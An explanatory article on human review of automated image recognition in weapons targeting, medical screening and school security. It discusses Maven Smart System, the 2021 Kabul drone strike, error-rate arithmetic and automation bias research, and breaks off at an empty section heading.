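# Human Verification of Automated Vision Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems and Weapons

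## What the machine decides and what the human checks

Automated recognition is software that assigns a label, such as "military vehicle" or "handgun", to something in an image or other sensor data. Hospitals use it to mark suspicious regions on medical scans, and a radiologist looks at the scan before anyone treats the patient. Schools and other public buildings use it to search camera footage for guns, and a person often views the frame before anyone calls the police. Armed forces use it to find targets in drone and satellite imagery.

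The software makes mistakes in all of these settings, and the usual safeguard is human verification, in which a person examines the evidence for the machine's output and can reject it before anyone acts. A person who approves the output without examining the evidence is rubber-stamping. Both kinds of approval look the same in a log, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether the person examined the evidence. How much protection an approval provides depends on what the software has already decided before the person sees anything, and on exactly what the person is confirming.

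### From image to action

When a drone films a road, for example, a computer-vision model, software trained on large numbers of labelled pictures, searches each frame for patches that resemble the objects in those pictures. It draws a box around each patch it finds, a step called detection. The model then gives the box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1.

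The score measures how strongly the patch matches the pattern the model has learned for trucks. This may differ from the chance that the label is right, though the two are easily confused. Of the boxes that score 0.9, well under nine in ten may contain a truck, particularly if the light, the camera angle or the trucks differ from those in the training pictures. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed their recognition software getting worse as the weather changed, and went back to the developers to improve it.

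The system then displays only the boxes that score at or above a threshold, which the developers or users choose. The boxes typically appear as coloured outlines over video or a map. A person reviews them and approves or rejects them, and then somebody acts on the decision. For example, a police dispatcher sends a patrol, a doctor orders a biopsy, or a crew fires a missile.

The person comes in late in this sequence. Someone who reviews only the boxes on the screen can reject a wrong one but can't notice a truck that the model missed or the threshold filtered out. To catch those, they also have to watch the raw footage, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

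### What the threshold trades

A false positive is a label applied where it doesn't belong, such as a farm truck marked as military. A false negative is a failure to apply a correct label. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 vehicles pass the drone in a day and 50 of them are military.

| Threshold | Military vehicles flagged | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
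|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 2 | 95 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 43 | 7 | 38 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 22% |

A better model or sharper pictures could reduce both errors, but changing the threshold alone cannot. Whoever sets it is therefore deciding which error matters more, and no row is technically correct. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is usually the greater worry, so a clinic may accept many false alarms. In an air strike, a false positive can kill civilians, while a false negative can leave a real threat to one's own troops in place. The threshold also determines the reviewer's workload, which is 143 boxes a day in the top row and 45 in the bottom row.

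The results also depend on the base rate, the share of examined objects that belong to the class sought, which is 5 per cent on this road. If the same drone, with the same software and a threshold of 0.9, flies over a quieter district where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are military, it finds about 7 of the 10 and still flags about 10 civilian vehicles. Nearly 60 per cent of its flags are then wrong, up from 22 per cent.

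### Where the person stands

Human oversight is commonly arranged in one of three ways. A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each action before the system takes it. A person is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. In the third arrangement, often called "out of the loop", people only set limits beforehand. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists the types of target, the duration of the operation and the geographical area as examples of such limits. The machine then picks individual targets within those limits, and nobody confirms them.

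In practice, the first two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If that person is slow, distracted or unsure, a system with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop fires.

The same machine can be used in more than one of these arrangements. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the selected target independently of the operator. A setting and the unit's orders determine how much the human does.

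The labels also don't show how well the human does it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that having a human in or on the loop guarantees no particular quality of involvement. They add that the model of one person facing one machine is too simple for modern targeting, which involves several people and several connected systems, with the output of one step becoming the input of the next.

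### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A weapon that an operator supervises and can override is still autonomous if it can do this without the operator's input. A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. It may describe what is in the data, predict what an enemy will do or propose a target, and staff can use it long before any attack, when they are drawing up target lists.

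Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a human accepts the output and acts on it.

That extra step is why people often assume decision support is safe. Diplomats and scholars have spent years on autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may matter more. Officers offer the same reassurance in public. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a quote from a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post, he also praised AI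 tools for reducing processes that took hours or days to seconds.

A person who can and does reject bad outputs will stop some errors that an autonomous weapon would act on. But this safeguard depends on the person actually checking the outputs, and the software affects how they do so. A system that ranks targets influences which ones the user looks at. People also tend to rely on automated outputs more than the evidence warrants, which is known as automation bias. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, which still needs to be established. The software may also do more than advise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count automating the steps that carry out a decision among the defining functions of such systems, for example writing and sending the message that assigns a target to a unit.

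### A working example: Maven Smart System

The best-documented case is Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision-support platform for targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 largely to process drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is now the main contractor.

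*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, contains much of the public information about how the system works. The explainer is based on official demonstrations and unpublished company documents. The platform gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on a single map. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that blue boxes outline no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure.

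The system supports human decisions at more than one point. Human analysts are responsible for reviewing the labels. A user can then select a detected target, compare the available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result in the same interface. In the Army version that Probasco studied, the software routes strike requests through the chain of command for approval.

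Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The comparison is between an exercise, in which live rounds were fired at practice targets, and a real war. It also measures efficiency, not how often the 20 people approved a wrong label or whether they caught more or fewer mistakes than the 2,000. CSIS says the system speeds up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it publishes no error rates that would let a reader test this.

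The time available for each check is a reasonable concern. Army leaders told Probasco's team about a goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Use of Maven has since grown sharply. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of their 2026 war against Iran. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. These totals do not separate targets that began as a yellow box from those that came from older lists or other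 intelligence. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, and that the humans behind it may be unable to keep up.

### Four things that checking can mean

When an official promises that a human checks every target, the promise can refer to at least four different acts.

The narrowest check is confirming the label, such as whether a patch of pixels shows a truck. With a sharp image, this may take a trained analyst a few seconds. It is also the check that a platform like Maven makes easiest, because the bounding box and the picture are already on the screen.

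Examining an image more closely doesn't help a reviewer confirm that the data are current. A building can look exactly as the database describes it and have changed hands years ago. The reviewer needs the date of the image, the date of the intelligence record behind it and often a second source. Outdated data were decisive in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, where the site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the military record, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

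An attacker in war also has a legal duty to verify that a target is lawful, and a label such as "vehicle" or even "armed man" does not settle that. It depends on who the people are, what they are doing and how they use the object, and little of this may be visible from above. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven correctly detected a nearby vehicle that the American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, says the vehicle was carrying him and two friends home from a day's work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review, so the men's status remains in dispute, and confirming that the object was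 a vehicle would not have resolved it.

People who review a school camera's gun detections face a milder form of the same difficulty. They may see at once that the object is a real pistol but still have to work out whether the person carrying it is a police officer.

The last decision is whether to approve the act itself. A commander may accept that the target is genuine, the information is fresh and an attack would be lawful, and still refuse because of who is standing nearby, which weapon is available or what the strike would achieve. Similarly, a radiologist who agrees that a shadow is there still has to decide whether the patient needs a biopsy.

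A person can do any one of these checks without doing the others, and a large headquarters usually divides them among several people. An analyst confirms the label and passes the target on. The officer who approves the strike may assume that someone earlier checked the age of the imagery and the use of the building. Both can do their assigned jobs properly and still leave the date of the imagery unchecked.

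## The argument that a human must check

The case for human verification usually rests on five premises:

1. Automated recognition makes errors that nobody can foresee, especially in conditions unlike its training data.
2. People err differently from machines, so a person can catch many of the machine's errors.
3. What makes a target lawful or unlawful, such as surrender, injury or civilian use, often doesn't show in the image.
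4. The harm cannot be undone.
5. Someone must be answerable for the decision.

Better software could weaken the claims that machines err unpredictably and that people catch the errors, because both are about accuracy. The claim about lawful status is partly about accuracy too, since more sensors and better records could reveal some of what a single picture leaves out. The arguments from irreversible harm and answerability apply at any error rate, as does the objection, often made alongside them, that letting a machine decide whether a person dies offends human dignity. Anyone who defends the human check on accuracy alone has to give it up once the machine is more accurate without it.

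### Errors outside the training data

A recognition model's accuracy can fall sharply when images differ from its training images, even while its confidence scores stay high. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90 per cent. Air Force Times quotes Daniel Simpson, the general who disclosed the result, as calling the model "confidently wrong". He blamed the training data.

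Maven's models have repeatedly performed poorly in unfamiliar conditions. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of the first models' detections were wrong when they were sent to Somalia in 2017. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In early 2022 the models were not adapted to Ukraine's snow or to tanks. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how the team gathered new satellite pictures, retrained the models overnight and began to find the tanks in the long column heading for Kyiv.

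As the Ukrainian case shows, engineers can often fix such a weakness quickly once they know about it, but it is hard to discover before the software is in use. Snow and jungle seem like obvious causes in hindsight, but others are harder to guess. For example, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson describes how ocean spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make the algorithm lose the ship it was tracking.

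Tests and simulations give only a partial picture of how these systems perform and fail, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Hughes, a legal scholar who has studied deep learning in target recognition, warns that such algorithms can appear to work as intended when they do not. For example, a hypothetical model that recognised tanks by the tracks they leave in sand would do well in every desert test but could fail elsewhere.

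An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape made a recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The group argues that people should stay involved because they can recognise such attacks when algorithms can't. This argument is convincing for tape on a road sign, which would hardly confuse a driver, but less so for camouflage and decoys, which armies developed to fool people.

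### How accurate is the software now?

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are now out of date, and because they combine different kinds of error, they don't show how often the software labelled a civilian object as military.

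Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a newer figure. CSIS says the platform's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises but gives no accuracy rate. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the 18th Airborne Corps tests its algorithms every 90 days, so newer measurements presumably exist.

The public evidence from 2026 is mostly testimony, and it is mixed. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged, Air Force Times reports. This is one manufacturer's estimate of how many targets the system misses, and it does not cover objects it labels wrongly. Manson said in March that automatic target recognition on American drones had not been successful.

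By contrast, Pierson's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) calls computer vision a mature technology for detecting changes and tracking objects. Pierson, a former head of analysis at the US agency responsible for satellite imagery, complains that analysts treat the software as merely advisory "even when models outperform human-only workflows".

These accounts can all be right, because they concern different tasks. Pierson notes that an intelligence analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while someone choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Such distinctions require detailed labels, which go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment. The premise about unforeseen errors has therefore weakened for finding vehicles in clear, familiar imagery, but it remains strong for identifying hidden or altered vehicles in a new place.

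### What the image leaves out

Even correct labels can lead to an unlawful attack, because a target's legal status often depends on facts the sensor doesn't record. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) gives the example of an American gunship that attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. The crew were using infrared sensors at two in the morning. They could see the building but not the markings and flag that identified it as a hospital, because infrared doesn't show colour.

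Krebs also describes an Israeli attack on a Gaza beach in July 2014, which killed four children whom drone operators had taken for Hamas fighters. The Israeli state later told the country's High Court that its forces could not have identified the figures as children. An expert who reviewed the footage agreed that they were very hard to distinguish from adults, though people on the ground had easily seen that they were children.

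Surrender and injury raise the same problem. A man lying still beside a rifle may be a sniper or a casualty, and the law protects the casualty. Human Rights Watch argues that such decisions need judgement about context, which statistical inference cannot replace. Hughes likewise argues that deep-learning algorithms cannot understand context.

This evidence shows that the image is insufficient, but it does not establish that adding a human reviewer is enough. People were watching the screens in Kunduz and Gaza, and they could not see what the sensor had not captured. A reviewer helps with this problem only by getting information the image lacks, for example by calling nearby troops, consulting a list of protected sites or waiting.

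Sometimes the attacker already has the missing information. In January 2009, Israeli soldiers ordered about 100 members of the Al-Samouni family in Gaza into one house. The next morning, according to the Israeli military's investigation, commanders mistook firewood in a grainy drone picture for rocket-propelled grenades. The shelling that followed killed 21 people. The ground battalion knew who was in the house, and Krebs concludes that those deciding on the strike apparently disregarded the battalion's information.

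Software could fill some of these gaps. The gunship over Kunduz had a system that could have warned the crew that their target was on the no-strike list, but the list hadn't fully loaded before take-off. A working database might have stopped the human crew from attacking, but it would not help when a man raises his hands while the missile is being prepared.

### People misidentify too: the Kabul strike

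The most serious objection to requiring a human check is that people get targets wrong too. The 2024 figures imply that trained analysts were wrong about one time in six. Before the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, people watched the target all day and still misidentified it. Kraus notes that Maven played no part in that strike.

Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians during the evacuation. According to intelligence reports, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, ISIS-K, would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack. U.S. Central Command (2021) said at a press briefing that leaders at the airport and the strike team had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence in 36 hours, some of them conflicting. It also said that as many as six drones were watching a compound linked to ISIS-K when a white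 Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m.

The team followed the car for eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The car stopped at the group's office, where men unloaded bags and jugs and later loaded water containers that the team mistook for explosives. At 4:53 p.m., a missile hit the car in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

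General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led Central Command, said "this was not a rushed strike". In the same briefing he cited "extreme time pressure" and said the team had not had time to study the target's pattern of life. The team had eight hours, long enough to collect a great deal of video, but believed throughout that an attack was imminent.

Krebs uses the released part of the military's investigation to reconstruct how the error grew. Analysts described Ahmadi's route as erratic and his driving as evasive. They took the care with which men loaded the car as a sign of explosives. A motorcycle that appeared nearby matched a detail in the original warning, and when someone shut the courtyard gate, the analysts took it as a sign of a staging site. The investigators identified confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Krebs found no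 mention in the released pages of any attempt to check the licence plate or identify the driver.

After commanders had approved the strike, a new report came in that the target would delay the attack until the next day, so the threat was no longer imminent. The team went ahead because it did not want to lose sight of the car.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led a second inquiry for the Air Force, saw no reason to doubt the original intelligence. Janes reports that he concluded the mistake was probably in linking that intelligence to the particular house and car. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) also reports his finding that the team did not notice a child just before the strike.

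One member of the Maven team has asserted that the ten victims would have lived if the project's work on drone video had not been delayed. A detector might have drawn attention to people in the courtyard. In Somalia, Maven's software once spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But in Kabul, trees and an overhang blocked part of the view, and poor video obscured the civilians. The central error was also a misjudgment of what the car meant, which even a perfect detector would not have corrected, because the team was looking for a white Corolla and the car was one.

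The Kabul strike is a single case that people know about because it went wrong, so it can't show how often people err. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Said himself advised against generalising from what he called a "very unique" strike. But the case is enough to show that human decisions are not an error-free standard for judging machines. Some advocates of automation make the opposite mistake. A key member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but the Pentagon's 2024 data show that machines can perform worse than people.

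### What a reviewer adds

A fair test compares the software alone with the software and a reviewer together. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military. The software flags 90 of them, but it also flags 198 (2 per cent) of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, so 31 per cent of its 288 flags are correct.

A careful reviewer removes 90 per cent of the false flags and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones, while a hasty reviewer removes only 30 per cent of the false flags and keeps 98 per cent of the true ones.

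| Who decides | Military vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Software and careful reviewer | about 86 | about 20 | 81% |
| Software and hasty reviewer | about 88 | about 139 | 39% |

Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the hasty reviewer approves about seven times as many civilian vehicles as the careful one. The careful reviewer also wrongly rejects four or five military vehicles. Neither reviewer can catch the ten military vehicles that the software never flagged.

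One reviewer with an hour for all 288 flags has 12.5 seconds for each, which may be enough to confirm a label but not to check anything else. Real workloads are also growing. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added large language models. Manson warns that this is eroding the ability to cross-check.

By the same arithmetic, better software weakens the accuracy argument for human review. If engineers cut the software's false flags from 2 per cent of civilian vehicles to 0.2 per cent, it would flag about 20 of them, and 82 per cent of its flags would be right without a reviewer. That is slightly better than the older software with the careful reviewer. Adding the careful reviewer to the new software would raise the share to about 98 per cent, provided that the reviewer still caught nine in ten of the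 remaining false flags, which may be the hardest to catch.

### When both make the same mistake

The general rule behind the example is:

P(both err) = P(machine errs) × P(human errs, given that the machine erred)

The machine wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles. The careful reviewer accepts 10 per cent of these false flags, so the machine and the reviewer both err on 0.2 per cent of civilian vehicles. The hasty reviewer accepts 70 per cent, which raises the share to 1.4 per cent.

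The person's ordinary error rate can be used as the second factor only if that person is no more likely to err on the images the software misjudges than on any others. On that assumption, the 2024 Maven figures of 40 per cent for the software and 16 per cent for the analysts would mean that both are wrong 6.4 per cent of the time.

In practice, fog, distance and camouflage make an image harder for both the analysts and the software. In the extreme case, the software would also fail on every image that the analysts got wrong, which is 16 per cent of all images. The analyst's check would then catch fewer than two-thirds of the software's errors, instead of the 84 per cent that the simple multiplication suggests.

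Automation bias raises the second factor further when people see the machine's answer before forming their own. If analysts accepted half of the software's wrong labels, the pair would be wrong on at least 20 per cent of images, compared with 16 per cent for analysts working alone. The joint error rate is hypothetical, but it shows how people who are more accurate than the machine can still do worse when checking its answers than when working alone.

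This dependence can also affect software testing. General Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps told AFCEA that in the Corps's procedure, the system labels something a tank and the analyst says, "Yes, that's a tank." If a label is scored as correct whenever the analyst agrees with it, wrong labels that the analyst accepts because the system suggested them will make the software look more accurate than it is. A better test would have analysts label the images before seeing the system's output.

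Shared data create the same problem even when the reviewer is fully alert. In the Minab school strike, a reviewer who compared the target with the outdated military record would have found a match. For such an error, the second factor is close to 1, and more time at the same screen won't reduce it.

The team in Kabul had several drones and many analysts, but they had the same warning in mind and were watching the same car, so one person's agreement added little to another's. The late report about a postponed attack came from a different source, so it could have exposed a shared error, but the team set it aside.

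### Do people and machines do better together?

The premise that people catch machines' errors can be tested. The largest review of the evidence, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments comparing people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working separately. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest but matters when the human is there to prevent mistakes.

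Within that average, combinations of people and AI tended to do worse on tasks that involved making a decision, as checking a target label does, and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Combining the two also tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone outperformed people.

Two of the experiments they discuss illustrate the difference. In one, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine, whereas people who are weaker at it overrule the machine when they shouldn't.

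If the pattern carries over to targeting, a Maven analyst in 2024 was in the favourable position because they were right more often than the software. That advantage shrinks as the software improves, and it may already be gone for simple detection. This inference is tentative because the review pooled very different tasks and its experiments were published before mid-2023.

Later research suggests that the way human and machine answers are combined matters a great deal. Zöller and colleagues (2025) used more than 2,000 written medical cases to compare groups of doctors, groups of language models and mixed groups. The mixed groups gave the most accurate diagnoses because doctors and models tended to make different errors. The researchers collected the answers separately and merged them by a formula, so no doctor had seen a model's suggestion. The study is good evidence that people and machines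 can err differently, though it used text, not images. It doesn't show that a person who reviews a machine's output will benefit from the difference.

In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists supported by AI detected 29 per cent more cancers than pairs of radiologists reading in the usual way, with almost no increase in false positives. The trial shows that AI can improve on human practice, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists added anything to the AI's accuracy, because there was no group in which the AI decided alone.

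The premise that people catch machines' errors is only sometimes true. It is most likely to hold when reviewers are good at the task themselves, have information the machine lacks, and reach their own view before seeing the machine's decision.

### What better machines would not change

Even a rare error is more serious when it cannot be undone. A photo app can correct a mislabeled picture later, and a company can withdraw a faulty product. Human Rights Watch argues that withdrawing a faulty targeting system is not a sufficient safeguard, because the attacker has already used force without knowing enough about its effects. A hidden flaw in a model can also cause the same error in every unit that uses it before anyone discovers the flaw.

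But waiting can have irreversible effects too. One analyst in Kabul told investigators that the risk of failing to prevent an attack "weighed heavily". An air-defence crew that takes a minute to verify an incoming missile may be killed before it finishes. Irreversibility therefore supports checking first when there is time and when a wrong attack would do more harm than failing to attack. The balance also depends on location. Manson's sources told her that the military would accept more risk from algorithms at sea than in a city, where a miss hits civilians.

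The demand that someone be answerable has wide support within the armed forces. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, said in 2026 that a commander would ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". A machine can't be punished, resign or explain itself to the victims' families, so no gain in accuracy can meet this demand.

It's less clear that answerability requires a person to check each target. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area could answer for everything it does there. One reply is that it's unfair, and perhaps meaningless, to hold people responsible for errors they could not have foreseen. The argument then depends again on how predictable the software is. This moral question is separate from how the law assigns responsibility.

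A human decision also does not guarantee that anyone will face consequences. People made every decision on the day of the Kabul strike, and McKenzie said that he was fully responsible for it. The investigation found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon decided not to punish any of the troops involved.

The argument from dignity concerns the treatment of the person who may be killed. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and should therefore not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, letting a machine decide would be wrong even if it made fewer mistakes than a human.

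Critics answer that victims have a stronger interest in staying alive than in having a human decide their death. If the machine would kill fewer civilians by mistake, requiring a human decision would mean more civilian deaths. Defenders can accept those deaths, or they can argue that respect for a person requires someone to consider the reasons against killing them. The second answer sets a demanding standard for the human check. A reviewer who approves a flag every 12.5 seconds has no time to consider such reasons, so the approval would not satisfy the argument from dignity even if every label were correct.

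## Automation bias: what it is and how it arises

Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its reliability or the evidence warrants. A reviewer with 12.5 seconds for each flag will approve some wrong labels for lack of time, but automation bias can lead people to approve wrong labels even when they have plenty of time and the evidence against the label is on the screen. Psychologists studied it in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. Radiologists have since tested it on people judging images that software has already marked, a task close to a target analyst's.

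*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output. For example, software might label a phone in a school's camera footage as a handgun, and the person reviewing the frame might call the police even though the phone's lit screen is visible. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no warning. For example, a radiologist who would have spotted a bulge in an artery without the software might miss it because the software didn't mark it.

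Although someone who sees only the boxes the software flagged may avoid commission errors, they cannot catch what it missed, however alert they are. The workflow itself can therefore cause failures that look like omission errors.

### What automation bias is not

Complacency is a drop in monitoring. Kahn and colleagues report that in 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving software and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". Complacency easily leads to omission errors. But automation bias can also affect someone who is watching closely, sees contrary evidence and gives it too little weight.

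Anchoring is the tendency to be swayed by the first opinion one receives, whether from a person or a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers reviewed breast-screening cases after receiving a first opinion from either a radiologist or an AI system. When the first opinion was wrong, they had about twice the odds of reaching the right answer if that opinion came from the AI rather than a radiologist. They seem to have deferred more to a colleague than to the machine. But final accuracy was lower when the AI gave the first opinion (80.8 per cent) than when a radiologist did (85.0 per cent), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

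Loss of skill develops more slowly, and it remains when someone switches the software off. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who had routinely used AI to find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 per cent before they started using the software to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study only compared these two periods, so some other change between them may explain the fall.

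Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting or discounting automated advice that is worth considering. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both. A clinic that makes its staff afraid to trust the software may therefore miss cancers that the software would have found.

### When trusting the machine is reasonable

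Relying on a tool that is usually right is not in itself a bias. Suppose software labels vehicles correctly in 95 of every 100 hazy images, an analyst working alone labels 80 correctly, and no other evidence is available. An analyst who always accepts the software's label will approve five wrong labels in every 100. Overruling the software on a hunch would probably produce more errors. In hindsight, each of the five errors looks like carelessness, even though accepting the labels was the analyst's best available policy.

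One wrong approval therefore doesn't prove automation bias. An investigator has to show either that the person would have done better without the aid or that they ignored available evidence that contradicted the aid.

Researchers can compare people's decisions on the same images with and without the software. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, did this with nine radiologists and 20 brain scans. They used a commercial program that detects aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery that can burst. The program had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm in ten of the scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the program's marks and once without.

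The three least experienced radiologists produced 30 ratings of these harmless spots under each condition. They were less than certain that the spot was harmless in 23 of the 30 ratings with the software's marks, compared with 11 without them. The software therefore accounts for only about half of the 23, since the spots resemble aneurysms and worry some inexperienced readers even without the marks.

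Some researchers count any answer that matches an AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, uses this measure.

Changing a decision after seeing an AI's output is also ambiguous, since it can reflect automation bias or good use of the tool. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they had changed their rating of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, after seeing the AI's output. Their answers divided fairly evenly between an overlooked finding that the AI had highlighted, greater trust in the AI than in their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. Looking again at an overlooked finding is good use of the tool. When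 trainees changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. This is more worrying because nothing new in the image had persuaded them.

Outside the laboratory, investigators cannot rerun an air strike or an arrest without the software to see whether people would have decided differently, so they usually have to ask what contrary evidence was available and whether anyone looked at it.

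### The cockpit experiments

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid on identical events. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's work on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

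Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent of them. The aided group also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of the group followed all six, and only one student followed none.

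These results are strong evidence of bias. The unaided students' performance shows that the events were easy to notice, and the aid's wrong instructions contradicted instruments that the students knew were perfectly reliable. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain the result, because the students underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94.

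Yet students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against about 84 for the others. So an aid can raise average performance while making people much worse on the occasions when it fails. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on how much harm the failures do. Each error counts the same in a game with gauges, but in targeting, a few approved errors could outweigh a large number of correct labels that arrived slightly sooner.

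Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related simulation in which professional pilots, rather than students, made the same kind of error. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Although the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

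### How the bias arises

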